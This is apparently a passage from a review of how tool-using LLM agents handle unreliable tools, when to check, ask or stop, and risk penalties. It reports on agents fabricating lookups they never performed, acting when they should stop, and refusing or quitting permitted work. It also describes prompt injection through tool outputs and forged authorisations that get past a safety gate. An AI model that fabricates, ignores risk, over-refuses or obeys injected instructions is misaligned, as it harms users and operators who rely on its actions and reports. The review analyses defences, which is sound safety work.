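9.47 − 5 × 5.26 − 1 = −17.8

Leaving the record alone would have been worth 0. The check made matters worse, because it used a call and led the agent to take an action it would otherwise have rejected.

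This matters even if the agent is unsure whether the tools share a copy. If they do with probability c, the plan is worth 2.3 − 20.1c, which is negative once c exceeds about 11%. As with the stuck tool, the remedy is to include the possible shared fault in the hidden state. A disagreement between the tools would then show that they are not reading the same copy. The agent also needs to know where each tool gets its data and to prefer a check that uses a different source.

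None of the experiments described here varies how closely two tools' errors are related, so the evidence for this remedy is indirect. Yang and colleagues' verification prompt reduced the adoption of false search answers by only 5.4 points in a test where every further search repeated the error. It reduced the adoption of false code executor outputs by 9.8 points. The executor corrupted every number it printed, so even a program that added 2 and 2 would have revealed the fault. The tasks differed in other respects, but the comparison is consistent with the idea that extra calls help only if they can return something different.

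### Tools that stop working during a session

An agent may also learn correctly which tool to trust, then fail to notice when that changes. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent schedules meetings and has three groups of tools that do the same job, but only one group works at a time. The working group changes after turn 15 and may change again after turns 40 and 65, while the tool descriptions stay the same. In control runs, the working group does not change at one of the later points.

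The Beta counts described earlier show the difficulty. Suppose an agent starts with Beta(1, 1) for each group and uses the first group successfully 15 times, which gives Beta(16, 1). If it counts all results equally, it will need 16 failures in a row before it rates this group below one it has never tried. If it halves its old counts before adding each result, four failures are enough.

Ye measured the share of calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplied these shares. An agent that made half its calls to the right group after each of two changes would score 0.25. The table compares the ordinary agent with one whose prompt told it to reuse the most recently successful tool and to switch groups after a failure. It also shows how often the agent missed the working group entirely when that group had never worked before.

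| Model | Score: ordinary prompt | Score: adaptive prompt | Turns that missed a newly working group: ordinary, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36%, 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34%, 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61%, 52% |

The adaptive prompt worked very well for the two models with the highest scores on a general capability index, and hardly at all for the other two. With only four models, the link to capability is tentative. A low score did not necessarily mean that the work failed. Without the prompt, GPT-5.5 usually called the tool group that worked along with one or both of the others, so it completed most turns but made extra calls. Extra calls are harmless when looking up free times in a calendar but could be dangerous with tools that make payments or delete records. DeepSeek-V4-Pro more often chose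 one group early and kept using it whether or not it still worked.

The change was also easier to detect than most changes in real tools. A group that had stopped working returned a failure message every time, so one call was enough to reveal the change. If a status tool's database starts to lag, the tool keeps returning normal replies, so an instruction to switch after a failure never takes effect. The agent would have to compare some outputs with an outside source to notice the lag. Ye suggests making reliability partly random in future tests, so that no single result reveals a change.

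### Errors along a chain of calls

When each call depends on earlier replies, a small mistake might grow as it passes along the chain. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give conditions that limit this growth. For each of T calls, they measure distortion on a scale from 0 to 1, based on missing or wrong facts and on differences in meaning. D(T) is the total. Their theorem can be written as follows: with probability at least 1 − η,

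D(T) ≤ E[D(T)] + (1 + C) × √(2T × ln(1/η))

where C = α / (1 − βB). Here β is the share of a reply's influence that remains one step later, B is the number of later queries that each reply feeds into, and α measures how strongly a change at one step affects later distortion. The total therefore stays within a margin of its expected value, and that margin grows only with the square root of the number of calls.

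The theorem requires βB to be less than 1. With β = 0.7, this holds if each reply leads to one further query but not if it leads to two. An agent that uses one search result to decide what to do with 20 records could easily violate this condition.

In tests with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, two small models from 2024, distortion grew by about 0.5 per call over chains of ten calls. Fan and colleagues report that the results stayed within the predicted limits and that errors did not grow exponentially even over 60 calls. This is weaker support than it seems, because each call can add at most 1, so the total cannot grow faster than the number of calls, whatever the agent does. With an expected total of 5 after ten calls and η = 0.05, the upper limit is at least 12.7, while the largest possible total is 10. At the same growth rate, the limit would stay above the largest possible total until about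 24 calls, even if C were zero. The growth rate also depends heavily on the measure. Distortion was about 80% lower when the researchers scored only meaning than when they scored only exact facts, because exact matching counts paraphrases as errors.

Fan and colleagues recommend regularly returning to a trusted source after a certain number of calls (re-grounding) and using fewer summaries where exact values matter. They do not report how well re-grounding works in their conference paper. The HotpotQA study offers some indirect support for re-grounding, since agents usually recovered from one false output when later calls returned the truth.

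Long chains can also fail for reasons that have little to do with tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs back to the point where the fault entered. In 42% of them, the agent had made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% it had fabricated something, such as a lookup it never performed. In ten runs, a managing agent had garbled the task it gave its team, so the agents that did the work never saw the real question. Better estimates of tool reliability would not have prevented these failures. Agents also repaired many of their early errors, so the first mistake in a log is not necessarily the one that caused the failure.

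### Outputs written by an adversary

All the methods so far assume that a tool's errors occur at some rate the agent could in principle learn. If an adversary writes the output, no fixed error rate describes it, because the adversary can choose when to lie. A status tool may return "stale" for 20% of live records overall but every time for the one record the adversary wants deleted. A long history of accurate reports gives no protection, since the adversary may have waited for a valuable target.

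After two "stale" reports, an agent that relies on the usual error rates assigns a probability of 0.988 to the record being stale. With λ = 1, it values deletion at 8.7. If an adversary controls both reports and makes them "stale" whatever the record's status, they carry no information, so the correct probability is still 0.8 and deletion is worth −12. A third or fourth report through the same channel would not help, because the adversary can supply those too.

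The agent could include the possibility of an attack in its hidden state, as with a stuck tool, but the probability would depend on what an attacker could gain and on how the agent makes decisions. For example, if the agent requires two confirmations before deleting anything, an attacker can respond by forging both. For high-stakes actions, the designer can instead assume that any output an outsider could have written may be false in the most damaging way, and require evidence from a source the outsider cannot change. The agent then gives up some benefit whenever there is no attack.

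Experiments on this problem are at an early stage. When *ToolGate* fed an agent false claims that an object in a picture was absent, the agent's correct belief collapsed, and a prompt encouraging scepticism only partly restored it. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats untrusted tool feedback as a security problem and studies defences against it. A tool output can also contain an instruction, such as a sentence on a web page that tells the agent to delete the record. The agent may then follow the instruction without consulting its belief, so even a correct probability and a high λ would not stop it. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool use, lists injected instructions, fabricated data and outdated copies among the faults that future versions should test.

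## Experiments on when to check, ask or stop

A belief is useful only if it changes what the agent does. The simplest test is whether the agent gathers more information when doing so is worthwhile, and stops when no available action is good enough. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found agents both acting too soon and checking or asking when no answer would change their choice.

### Acting too soon

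*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, isolates the decision to answer or refuse. The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions under different scoring rules, varying only the points for right and wrong answers. Refusals always scored zero. The prompt stated the points and told the model to maximize its score. Since the model's knowledge stayed the same, differences in how often it refused reflect how it responded to the stakes.

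If a right answer earns r, a wrong one loses c, and the model is right with probability p, answering is worthwhile when

p > c / (r + c)

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one, the model should answer only if it is at least 89% sure. With a reward of 4 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 20%. Each question had four choices, so even a random guess is right 25% of the time, and the model should answer every question. The table gives the share of questions that three models from 2024 refused on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions.

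| Points for a right and a wrong answer | Best policy | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −1 | Never answer | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 and −8 | Answer if at least 89% sure | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 and −4 | Answer if at least 80% sure | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 4 and −1 | Always answer | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 8 and −1 | Always answer | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 and 0 | Always answer | 1% | 2% | 2% |

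The models refused more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly often enough. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, answering could never raise the score, yet GPT-4o answered 93% of the questions. The paper also reports that models sometimes refused when even a guess would have raised their expected score, but this affected at most 6% of questions.

The researchers then replaced the questions with a game in which one of four boxes contains a prize. Under the same scoring, the models declined to open a box 93–100% of the time when opening one would lose points on average. The models calculated expected values in 95 of 100 sampled replies, compared with four of 100 sampled replies to the science questions. One model that was 95% sure of its answer declined to give it because a loss of 8 points seemed too large, although answering had an expected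 value of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points.

Dividing the decision into three separate model calls helped. The model first answered the question, then stated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8, the average score of six models on GPQA rose from −3.47 to −1.31, and GPT-4o's from −3.21 to −0.05. Putting the same three steps in one prompt did not reliably help.

Even with separate calls, all six models scored below zero, the score for refusing every question. The paper concludes that models have the necessary skills but fail to combine them. However, an agent that followed the rule with calibrated confidence would average at least zero, so the remaining losses suggest that overconfidence is also a cause. In a smaller test, two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate calls. None of the models had tools, so they could not check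 an answer before deciding.

### Checking whatever it costs

An agent may run a check simply because one is available. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether agents adjust their checking to the resources it uses. Their method gives the agent a prior over the hidden state, such as the chance that it already knows an answer, and lets the agent decide what to do.

The experiments began with a game in which one of several boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box or look inside one first, and each look multiplies the final reward by a discount γ. Suppose three boxes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of holding the prize. Guessing at once has an expected reward of 0.6. Looking first has an expected reward of 0.74 if γ is 0.8, but only 0.45 if γ is 0.5. The agent therefore needs to know both the probabilities and the discount to choose well.

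Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, 100 such games with three boxes:

| What the agent had | Games in which it followed the researchers' rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither probabilities nor reasoning mode | 11% | 0.441 |
| Reasoning mode only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |
| The rule itself | 100% | 0.649 |

No agent could have followed the rule reliably without the probabilities, so the low scores in the first two rows partly reflect missing information. The third row is more informative because it shows that the probabilities did not help until the model could reason about them. Average reward is a better measure than agreement with the rule, because following the rule can lower the reward. Under the rule, the agent guesses once a box's probability exceeds γ and otherwise looks in the most likely box. With three equally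 likely boxes and γ = 0.4, the agent should look according to the rule, but looking has an expected reward of at most 0.267, compared with 0.333 for guessing.

In a more realistic test, the same model answered 1,000 factual questions and could run one search before each answer. Searching multiplied the reward by a number between 0.1 and 0.65. Without its reasoning mode, the model searched on 97.7% of questions, however much searching reduced the reward. It earned 0.244 on average, barely more than the 0.226 it would have earned by never searching. With reasoning, it searched on 61.4% and earned 0.283, but it tended to answer without searching whenever it had a plausible answer. When it also received a corrected estimate of its own confidence, it searched more often when searching reduced the reward less, and less often when searching reduced it more, but its average reward rose only slightly,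 to 0.293.

Training did not remove the habit either. In another task, the agent had to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the filename. It could run the code immediately or first test one feature of the format, such as the column separator. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent ran at least one test before its first attempt in every task, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty than testing. An agent that also received estimated probabilities for each format during training adjusted its choice to the penalties. It earned a higher average reward than the first agent (0.268 versus 0.259), with slightly lower accuracy (99.1% versus 99.7%).

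These gains are small, and always testing first is often reasonable. In the deletion scenario, an unnecessary check counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong deletion as a loss of 100. Routine checking is harder to justify when calls are slow, cost money or interrupt a person.

### What a question is worth

Before choosing a check, an agent can calculate the most that any check could be worth. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) compares the best decision an agent could make if it knew the true state with the best it can make now:

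EVPI = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

Here U(a, s) is the value of action a in state s, and both averages use the agent's belief. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) describes the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as the amount a decision maker would be willing to pay for perfect information.

In the deletion scenario after one "stale" report, with a benefit of 10, a harm of 100 and λ = 1, deleting at once is worth 4.21. An agent that knew the truth would delete only stale records and gain 10 × 18/19 = 9.47 on average. The EVPI is the difference, 5.26, so no check that costs more than this is worth running. The status check used earlier can be wrong, so it is worth only 3.26 before subtracting its cost.

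The same idea applies to questions for the user. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) ranked clarification questions about written posts by how much more complete each possible answer would make the post, weighted by the probability of that answer. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, applied it to tool calls. Their system, SAGE-Agent, lists the calls the user might want, gives each a probability π(c), and scores a question q by

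EVPI(q) = E[max π(c | answer)] − max π(c)

The score is the expected rise in the probability that the agent makes the right call. Suppose an operator asks an agent to delete "stale" records. The operator could mean all records without a login for a year (probability 0.5), all records of closed accounts (0.3), or only records that meet both conditions (0.2). If the agent acts now, its best guess will be right with probability 0.5. Asking which of the three the operator means would raise that probability to 1, so this question scores 0.5. The agent could instead ask, "Do you mean all records of closed accounts?" The answer would be "yes" with probability 0.3. After a "no", the agent's best guess would be right with probability 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. The overall probability of being right would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.71 = 0.8, so this question scores 0.3.

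SAGE-Agent scores each possible question and subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of times it has already asked about the same detail. It stops asking when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of its confidence in the most likely tool call. It also uses the tools' data to avoid unnecessary questions. If a user says "call Alex from work" and only one of two contacts named Alex has a work number, the agent calls that one without asking.

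On a benchmark that Suri and colleagues built, SAGE-Agent improved coverage of the ambiguous tasks by 7–39% over other methods and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. They also used their measure of uncertainty to train two small models for When2Call, which tests whether a model should answer, call a tool, ask a question or admit that it can't help. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3B model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7B model.

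The benchmark suits SAGE-Agent, which represents uncertainty about the values of known fields. The researchers made most of the ambiguous document requests by removing up to three arguments from a successful tool call and having GPT-4o write a request without them, so the missing information in these requests was always the value of a known field. The agent treats all values it cannot rule out as equally likely, so it does not use the fact that most users who ask for a delivery mean their home address.

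A more serious limitation for risky actions is that the score treats every wrong call as equally bad. Suppose an agent is 90% sure which records the operator means. A question that would settle it scores 0.1 whether or not a mistake can be undone. If the right call gains 10 and a wrong one loses nothing, the question raises the expected value from 9 to 10, so it is worth 1. If a wrong call loses 100, the agent should not act without asking, so the question raises the expected value from 0 to 10 and is worth 10.

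*Value of Information* (2026) calculates a question's value from the stakes of the task, and the agent stops asking when no question's value exceeds the penalty for asking it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that choosing the questions that most reduce uncertainty is a special case of this approach, in which the agent is rewarded only for certainty. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses a simpler rule. Its agent asks only questions whose answers could change the action, its target or its details, and every call counts against a fixed budget, even if it returns an error.

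The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), researchers supplied missing information at different points in long tasks. When they supplied missing input details a tenth of the way through one set of tasks, agents solved every task at least once in three attempts. When they waited until nine tenths of the way through, agents solved 75% of the tasks. By then the agents had often committed to an approach that was hard to change. On short tasks with a single correct sequence of tools, clarifying the goal helped mainly at the very beginning. Because the researchers supplied the information themselves, the experiments measured how much a well-timed answer helps, not whether agents know when to ask.

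### Tools that cost money and may fail

An agent can waste its budget by calling a tool again whenever the reply is not useful. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, using 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark of web services. They gave each tool a random price between 5 and 50 credits per call and each task a budget of 50 credits.

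Their system, INTENT, checks each call before the agent makes it. A small model simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call succeeded, while another estimates the probability ρ that each call returns what the agent needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability ρ, the agent needs 1/ρ attempts on average, so the expected cost of a step is

price / ρ

INTENT adds up these costs, multiplies the total by a caution factor (0.5 in the main tests), and blocks the call if the result exceeds the remaining budget. When a call is blocked, the agent sees the predicted costs and makes a new plan.

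In one example, a user asks for Google's financial accounts. The agent first chooses a 38-credit cash flow tool with a 35% chance of success, so the expected cost is about 109 credits. The next planned call adds 11. Half the total is 60, so INTENT blocks the plan. It also blocks a 7-credit tool with a 2% chance of success and an expected cost of 350. The agent then finds a third tool for 9 credits and finishes having spent 43. An ordinary agent that saw the prices and its remaining balance made the 38-credit call, then spent another 23 when it had only 12 left.

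| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: stayed within budget, solved | GPT-5 nano: stayed within budget, solved |
|---|---|---|
| No price information | 34.5%, 19.1% | 24.7%, 18.1% |
| Prices and balance in the prompt | 67.2%, 30.9% | 87.6%, 48.5% |
| BATS, an earlier budget tracker | 100%, 53.0% | 100%, 52.8% |
| One simulated future, without success probabilities | 100%, 58.9% | 100%, 71.4% |
| INTENT | 100%, 63.8% | 100%, 76.0% |

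Any program that blocks calls exceeding the budget will keep an agent within it, so the improvement that matters is in the share of tasks solved. Further tests with GPT-4.1 mini show how much of that improvement came from estimating each call's probability of success. The share fell from 63.8% to 59.3% when the agent assumed that every call would succeed, and to 59.7% when it used uncalibrated probabilities. It fell only to 62.7% when the tool's average success rate replaced the prediction for each call, so average success rates provided most of the benefit of using probabilities.

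Liu and colleagues describe price/ρ as a pessimistic estimate, because an agent may learn from a failure and write a better request. But the estimate is optimistic when failures persist. If a service is down or does not hold the data, every retry fails in the same way, just as a stuck status tool repeats the same report. The agent would then pay for each failed attempt when it should have stopped.

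### Giving up on a task

If no check can make any action safe enough, the agent should stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this in ToolEmu, which uses an LLM to simulate tools. Its 144 cases cover 36 sets of tools, including bank accounts, medical records and door locks. In each case, the user means no harm but leaves out something important, and the simulator sets up conditions that make a dangerous mistake more likely.

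The researchers compared three prompts. The baseline did not mention quitting. The second told the agent that it could quit at any time. The third also told it when it must quit, for example when it could not rule out negative consequences for any possible action, or when it needed more information to act safely. This prompt told the agent not to quit if a safe action was available or if it could safely get more information first.

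In one case, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the baseline prompt, the agent sends the money to the first address. With permission to quit, it notices the ambiguity but still sends the money. With the detailed instructions, it stops and asks which address to use.

An LLM judge scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table compares the baseline with the detailed instructions.

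| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 → 1.55 | 1.03 → 0.88 | 48% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 → 1.24 | 0.94 → 0.82 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
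| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 0.66 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.72 → 0.79 | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

On average, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Permission to quit without further guidance raised safety by only 0.17, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to a "compulsion to act". For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by 0.10. Most of the open models rarely quit and became slightly more helpful, which offset much of that loss in the average.

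The test shows that these agents often act when they should stop, but it can't measure how often they stop unnecessarily, because every case contains a dangerous ambiguity. An agent that quit immediately every time would earn the top safety score. A fair test of the instructions would also include many clear, harmless requests and count how many the agent abandoned.

### Simulated users and scores from a model

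Most of the studies of asking used an LLM as the user. Suri and colleagues gave the LLM a description of what the user wanted, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from the correct interpretation of the request. A simulated user's goal is always settled, but a real operator might not have decided what "stale" means, might answer a different question from the one the agent asked, or might approve the fiftieth request of the day without reading it. Studies with simulated users can test whether a question draws out a fact that the researchers have hidden, but they can't measure how much of a burden the interruption is to a person. The researchers choose the penalty for interrupting, which determines how many questions count as too many.

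Another problem is that a model scoring the results may miss errors. The paper on INTENT presents the Google example as a success, but the agent's final answer miscalculates the company's current liabilities by subtracting shareholders' equity from total liabilities. It then uses the result to suggest that Google may be short of cash. The agent kept to its budget and called suitable tools, but its answer would mislead a person relying on it. GPT-4.1 mini judged which tasks were solved, and it had also labelled the data used to teach INTENT when a call succeeds. If it accepts poor results in both roles, the score will not reveal the error.

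In the quitting study, Qwen3-32B simulated the tools and judged every run, and it was also one of the models tested. Comparing prompts under the same judge removes some of its bias, but only if the judge makes similar errors under each prompt. The judge can easily rate a run as safe when the agent does nothing, but it has more chances to miss a mistake in a run with ten tool calls. The answer-or-defer study and *Calibrate-Then-Act* avoid this problem by comparing answers with a known solution. Their results are easier to trust, but their tasks are much simpler than deciding whether to send someone's money.

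## Experiments that vary the strength of the risk penalty

A planner that subtracts λ times the expected harm should become more cautious as λ rises, giving up some benefit for each reduction in harm. Operators need to know whether real agents respond this way to λ or to a risk budget. Few studies have tried several settings and reported what changed. In one, behavior changed smoothly with the setting, but the system only ranked tools without using them. In another, an agent did act, but λ had no effect on safety because a separate rule provided all the protection. In other work from 2026 that scores caution and success separately, agents with nearly perfect safety scores often refused work they were allowed to do.

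### A penalty on risky steps

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, penalise risk along the agent's route to its goal. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, records what each tool needs and what it produces, then searches for the chain of tools with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk of the tools

Low-risk tools, such as searches, have a risk of 0, medium-risk tools, such as calendar updates, have 1, and high-risk tools, such as file deletion or money transfers, have 4. Two people assigned these levels according to whether an action can be reversed, is visible to outsiders or moves something of value. When they disagreed, the higher level applied. The agent sees only the tools for the next step of the chosen chain. A gate also hides every medium-risk or high-risk tool until the task's record contains a matching authorisation,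 such as a confirmed recipient for an email.

A longer chain that avoids one high-risk tool ranks above the shorter chain when λ exceeds the number of extra steps divided by 4. For five extra steps, the threshold is 1.25.

Iyer and Babu tested values of λ from 0 to 4 on 182 simulated office tasks. The agent was a script, not an LLM. As a worst case, it obeyed every malicious instruction planted in a tool's output if it could see the tool the instruction named. Each baseline showed the agent either all the tools, the ten that best matched the request, all that could currently run, or the next step of the shortest chain regardless of risk.

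| Method | Tasks completed | Planted instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best matches | 100% | 100% |
| Tools that can run now | 100% | 75% |
| Shortest chain, ignoring risk | 100% | 25% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0% |

The agent completed 89% of tasks when λ was 0.5 or less and all of them when λ was 1 or more. No planted instruction succeeded at any λ. Raising λ therefore increased task completion without improving safety, which is not the trade-off a risk penalty should produce. At low λ, the search chose a short chain through a risky tool, the gate hid that tool, and the agent could not continue. At higher λ, the search chose a longer chain that obtained the authorisation first. The gate provided the safety, and λ only kept the search from choosing chains that the gate would block.

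Seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, took a version of the test with λ fixed at 2, and none called the targeted tool. When the filter ignored risk, every model called it in exactly 25% of trials, the share of these tasks that contained a dangerous shortcut. Such different models would probably not produce identical figures if their own judgement mattered much, so the test mainly measures the filter. When the researchers let planted instructions forge an authorisation, the gate let the calls through and the attack success rate returned to 25%.

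### Why the response comes in steps

As with the plans in the deletion scenario, the preferred chain changes only at values of λ where two scores are equal. Suppose an agent can remove a record with one high-risk deletion, which scores 1 + 4λ, or with three steps that include one medium-risk move to an archive, which score 3 + λ. The scores are equal at λ = 2/3. The agent deletes the record below that value and archives it above it, so λ = 1 and λ = 4 lead to the same choice.

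The preferred chain can change at only a few values of λ, because step counts are whole numbers and there are only three risk levels. If the safer chain avoids one high-risk tool and is up to five steps longer, the preference can change only at λ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Iyer and Babu's results had a single visible jump. The drop to 89% matches the failure of 20 of the 182 tasks, and 20 tasks were built around a dangerous shortcut, so these tasks seem to have failed together at low λ and succeeded together at high λ. Tasks with detours of more varied length would probably have produced several smaller jumps.

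This makes a stepped control hard to adjust. An operator may raise λ several times with no effect, then change the agent's behaviour on many tasks with one more small increase.

### A smooth curve for ranking tools

λ had a smoother effect in a system that chooses which tools an agent will see. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, score each tool t for a request q as

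score(q, t) = relevance(q, t) − λ × risk(t)

Small neural networks predict both terms on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent receives a list of the five tools with the highest scores. The risk network learned from ratings of 6,108 tools on a scale from 1 to 5. Three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) rated each tool based on its name and description, and the researchers reviewed cases where the ratings differed by two or more. Tools rated 3 or higher, such as those that access sensitive data or make lasting changes, counted as risky.

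The table gives results for UltraTool, a collection of 2,032 tools with 1,000 test requests. NDCG@5 measures ranking quality from 0 to 1 and is highest when the relevant tools come first.

| λ | Share of risky tools in the top five | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.558 |
| 0.1 | 0.138 | 0.551 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.526 |

The first increase in λ lowered the risky share by 0.050 and ranking quality by only 0.007. The second lowered the risky share by 0.038 and ranking quality by 0.025, losing nearly five times as much quality per unit of risk removed. Operators should expect this pattern from a working penalty, because it first removes the risky tools that are easiest to replace. For comparison, the strongest of eight standard rerankers had a ranking quality of 0.505 and a risky share of 0.178.

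The ranking for a single request changes abruptly at particular values of the penalty weight λ. If a risky tool has a relevance of 0.80 and a risk of 0.75, and a safer one has 0.74 and 0.25, the safer tool moves ahead once λ exceeds 0.06/0.50 = 0.12. These values differ between requests, so the average over 1,000 requests changes gradually.

The penalty made results worse for requests that need a risky tool, which the average does not show. When λ rose from 0 to 0.1, the share of these requests with a suitable risky tool in the top five fell from 66.0% to 50.6%. On requests that needed only low-risk tools, the risky share was already small and fell from 0.026 to 0.015. The risk score depends only on the tool, so the penalty moves a deletion tool down the list even when the user has asked for a deletion. No agent used these lists, so the experiment does not measure how many harmful actions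 the penalty would prevent.

Li and colleagues also tested a fixed rule that allowed at most one risky tool in the top five where possible, along with limits on permissions and near-duplicates. They added it to a version of the system with λ = 0.1 that also shares scores between related tools. The rule cut the risky share from 0.145 to 0.073 and ranking quality from 0.562 to 0.522. Raising λ to 0.2 instead cut the risky share to 0.111 and ranking quality to 0.544. Both changes lost about 0.55 units of ranking quality for each unit of risky share removed, so the fixed rule offered no better trade-off here than a higher λ. The rule also used the same risk ratings that the researchers used to measure exposure, while the penalty relied on predicted ratings.

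### A budget for a whole task

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give the agent a budget for each task and subtract the cost of every step from it. Before each step, their system draws 200 possible outputs from the agent's model, calculates the cost of each and takes a weighted average of about the worst 5%.

If this estimate is below the remaining budget, the agent proceeds. If the two are equal, it takes the action and then stops. If the estimate is higher, the system rejects the action, restores the earlier record of the task and has the agent try another action. After about three failed attempts, the system gives a standard safe reply and ends the task.

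The cost is based on keyword rules and a risk score from GPT-5 mini. The rules classify a tool with "delete" in its name as high-risk and give it a base cost of 6, which is multiplied by 2.2 if the action is irreversible, for a total of 13.2. The budget in the main tests was 20, so by the rules alone an agent could delete one record but not a second, however strong the evidence that both were stale.

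Pan and colleagues measured harm mainly as the share of attacks that succeeded. With four larger models (Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), the system lowered the average success rate from 76.9% to 45.2% for attacks in the user's request, and from 48.6% to 29.7% for attacks hidden in material the agent reads. These are relative reductions of 41% and 39%, although Pan and colleagues state 48% and 70% in the paper's text. Task completion without attacks rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.6%.

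Raising the budget made agents more useful but less safe, as did lowering the tail cutoff, which includes more of the ordinary outcomes in the average. Pan and colleagues show these results only as curves, which move in the expected direction for all four models. They used the curves to choose the budget of 20 and the cutoff of 95%. Because the curves come from the same kind of attack test as the main results, the main results may be somewhat too favourable.

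Another experiment used an ordinary average instead of the tail estimate. Attacks in the user's request then succeeded 78.9% of the time on average, about as often as with no defence. But an average is lower than an estimate of the worst cases, so the same budget of 20 became a much looser limit. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether limiting the average cost would have worked as well as limiting the tail estimate if the budget had been smaller.

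The paper also reports that without the formula's extra weight on worse outcomes in the tail, attacks in the user's request succeeded against GPT-4o 67.5% of the time instead of 40.4%. This is hard to explain, because the formula gives the worst sampled outcome only about 5% more weight than the mildest one in the tail. The estimate is therefore almost an ordinary CVaR, and removing the weighting should change very little.

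### Several limits in order of priority

When harms have no common scale, an operator may prefer separate limits to a single weight. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for enforcing several limits in order of priority. The system computes several scores for each response and compares each with its threshold in that order. The first score above its threshold determines what the system does.

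In their two-score example, a high score for unsafe content makes the system decline to answer, and a high score for lack of variety makes it generate another response. The provider sets a budget for the cost of each intervention, and an algorithm uses past examples to choose the thresholds. If declining has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, the system can decline about 5% of responses, so the first threshold lies near the 95th percentile of the unsafe-content scores. The algorithm then sets the second threshold using only the responses that passed the first.

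The first budget in this example limits refusals instead of harm. A provider can therefore directly control excessive caution, but the budget can let unsafe responses through. If 10% of responses are unsafe and the system may decline at most 5% of all responses, at least half of the unsafe ones will pass the first filter.

Joshi and colleagues also tested the method on filtering text responses, with two safety limits and one limit on uncertainty. They used scores from an LLM judge and a measure of how predictable the text was. Each risk stayed close to its target. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average and assumes exchangeable cases, so it would often fail for an agent's tool calls.

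### Setting caution by prompt or by training

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to take the desired level of caution as an input with stating that level in the prompt, which would be easier. The level was the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages over. The researchers trained on levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested on the values in between.

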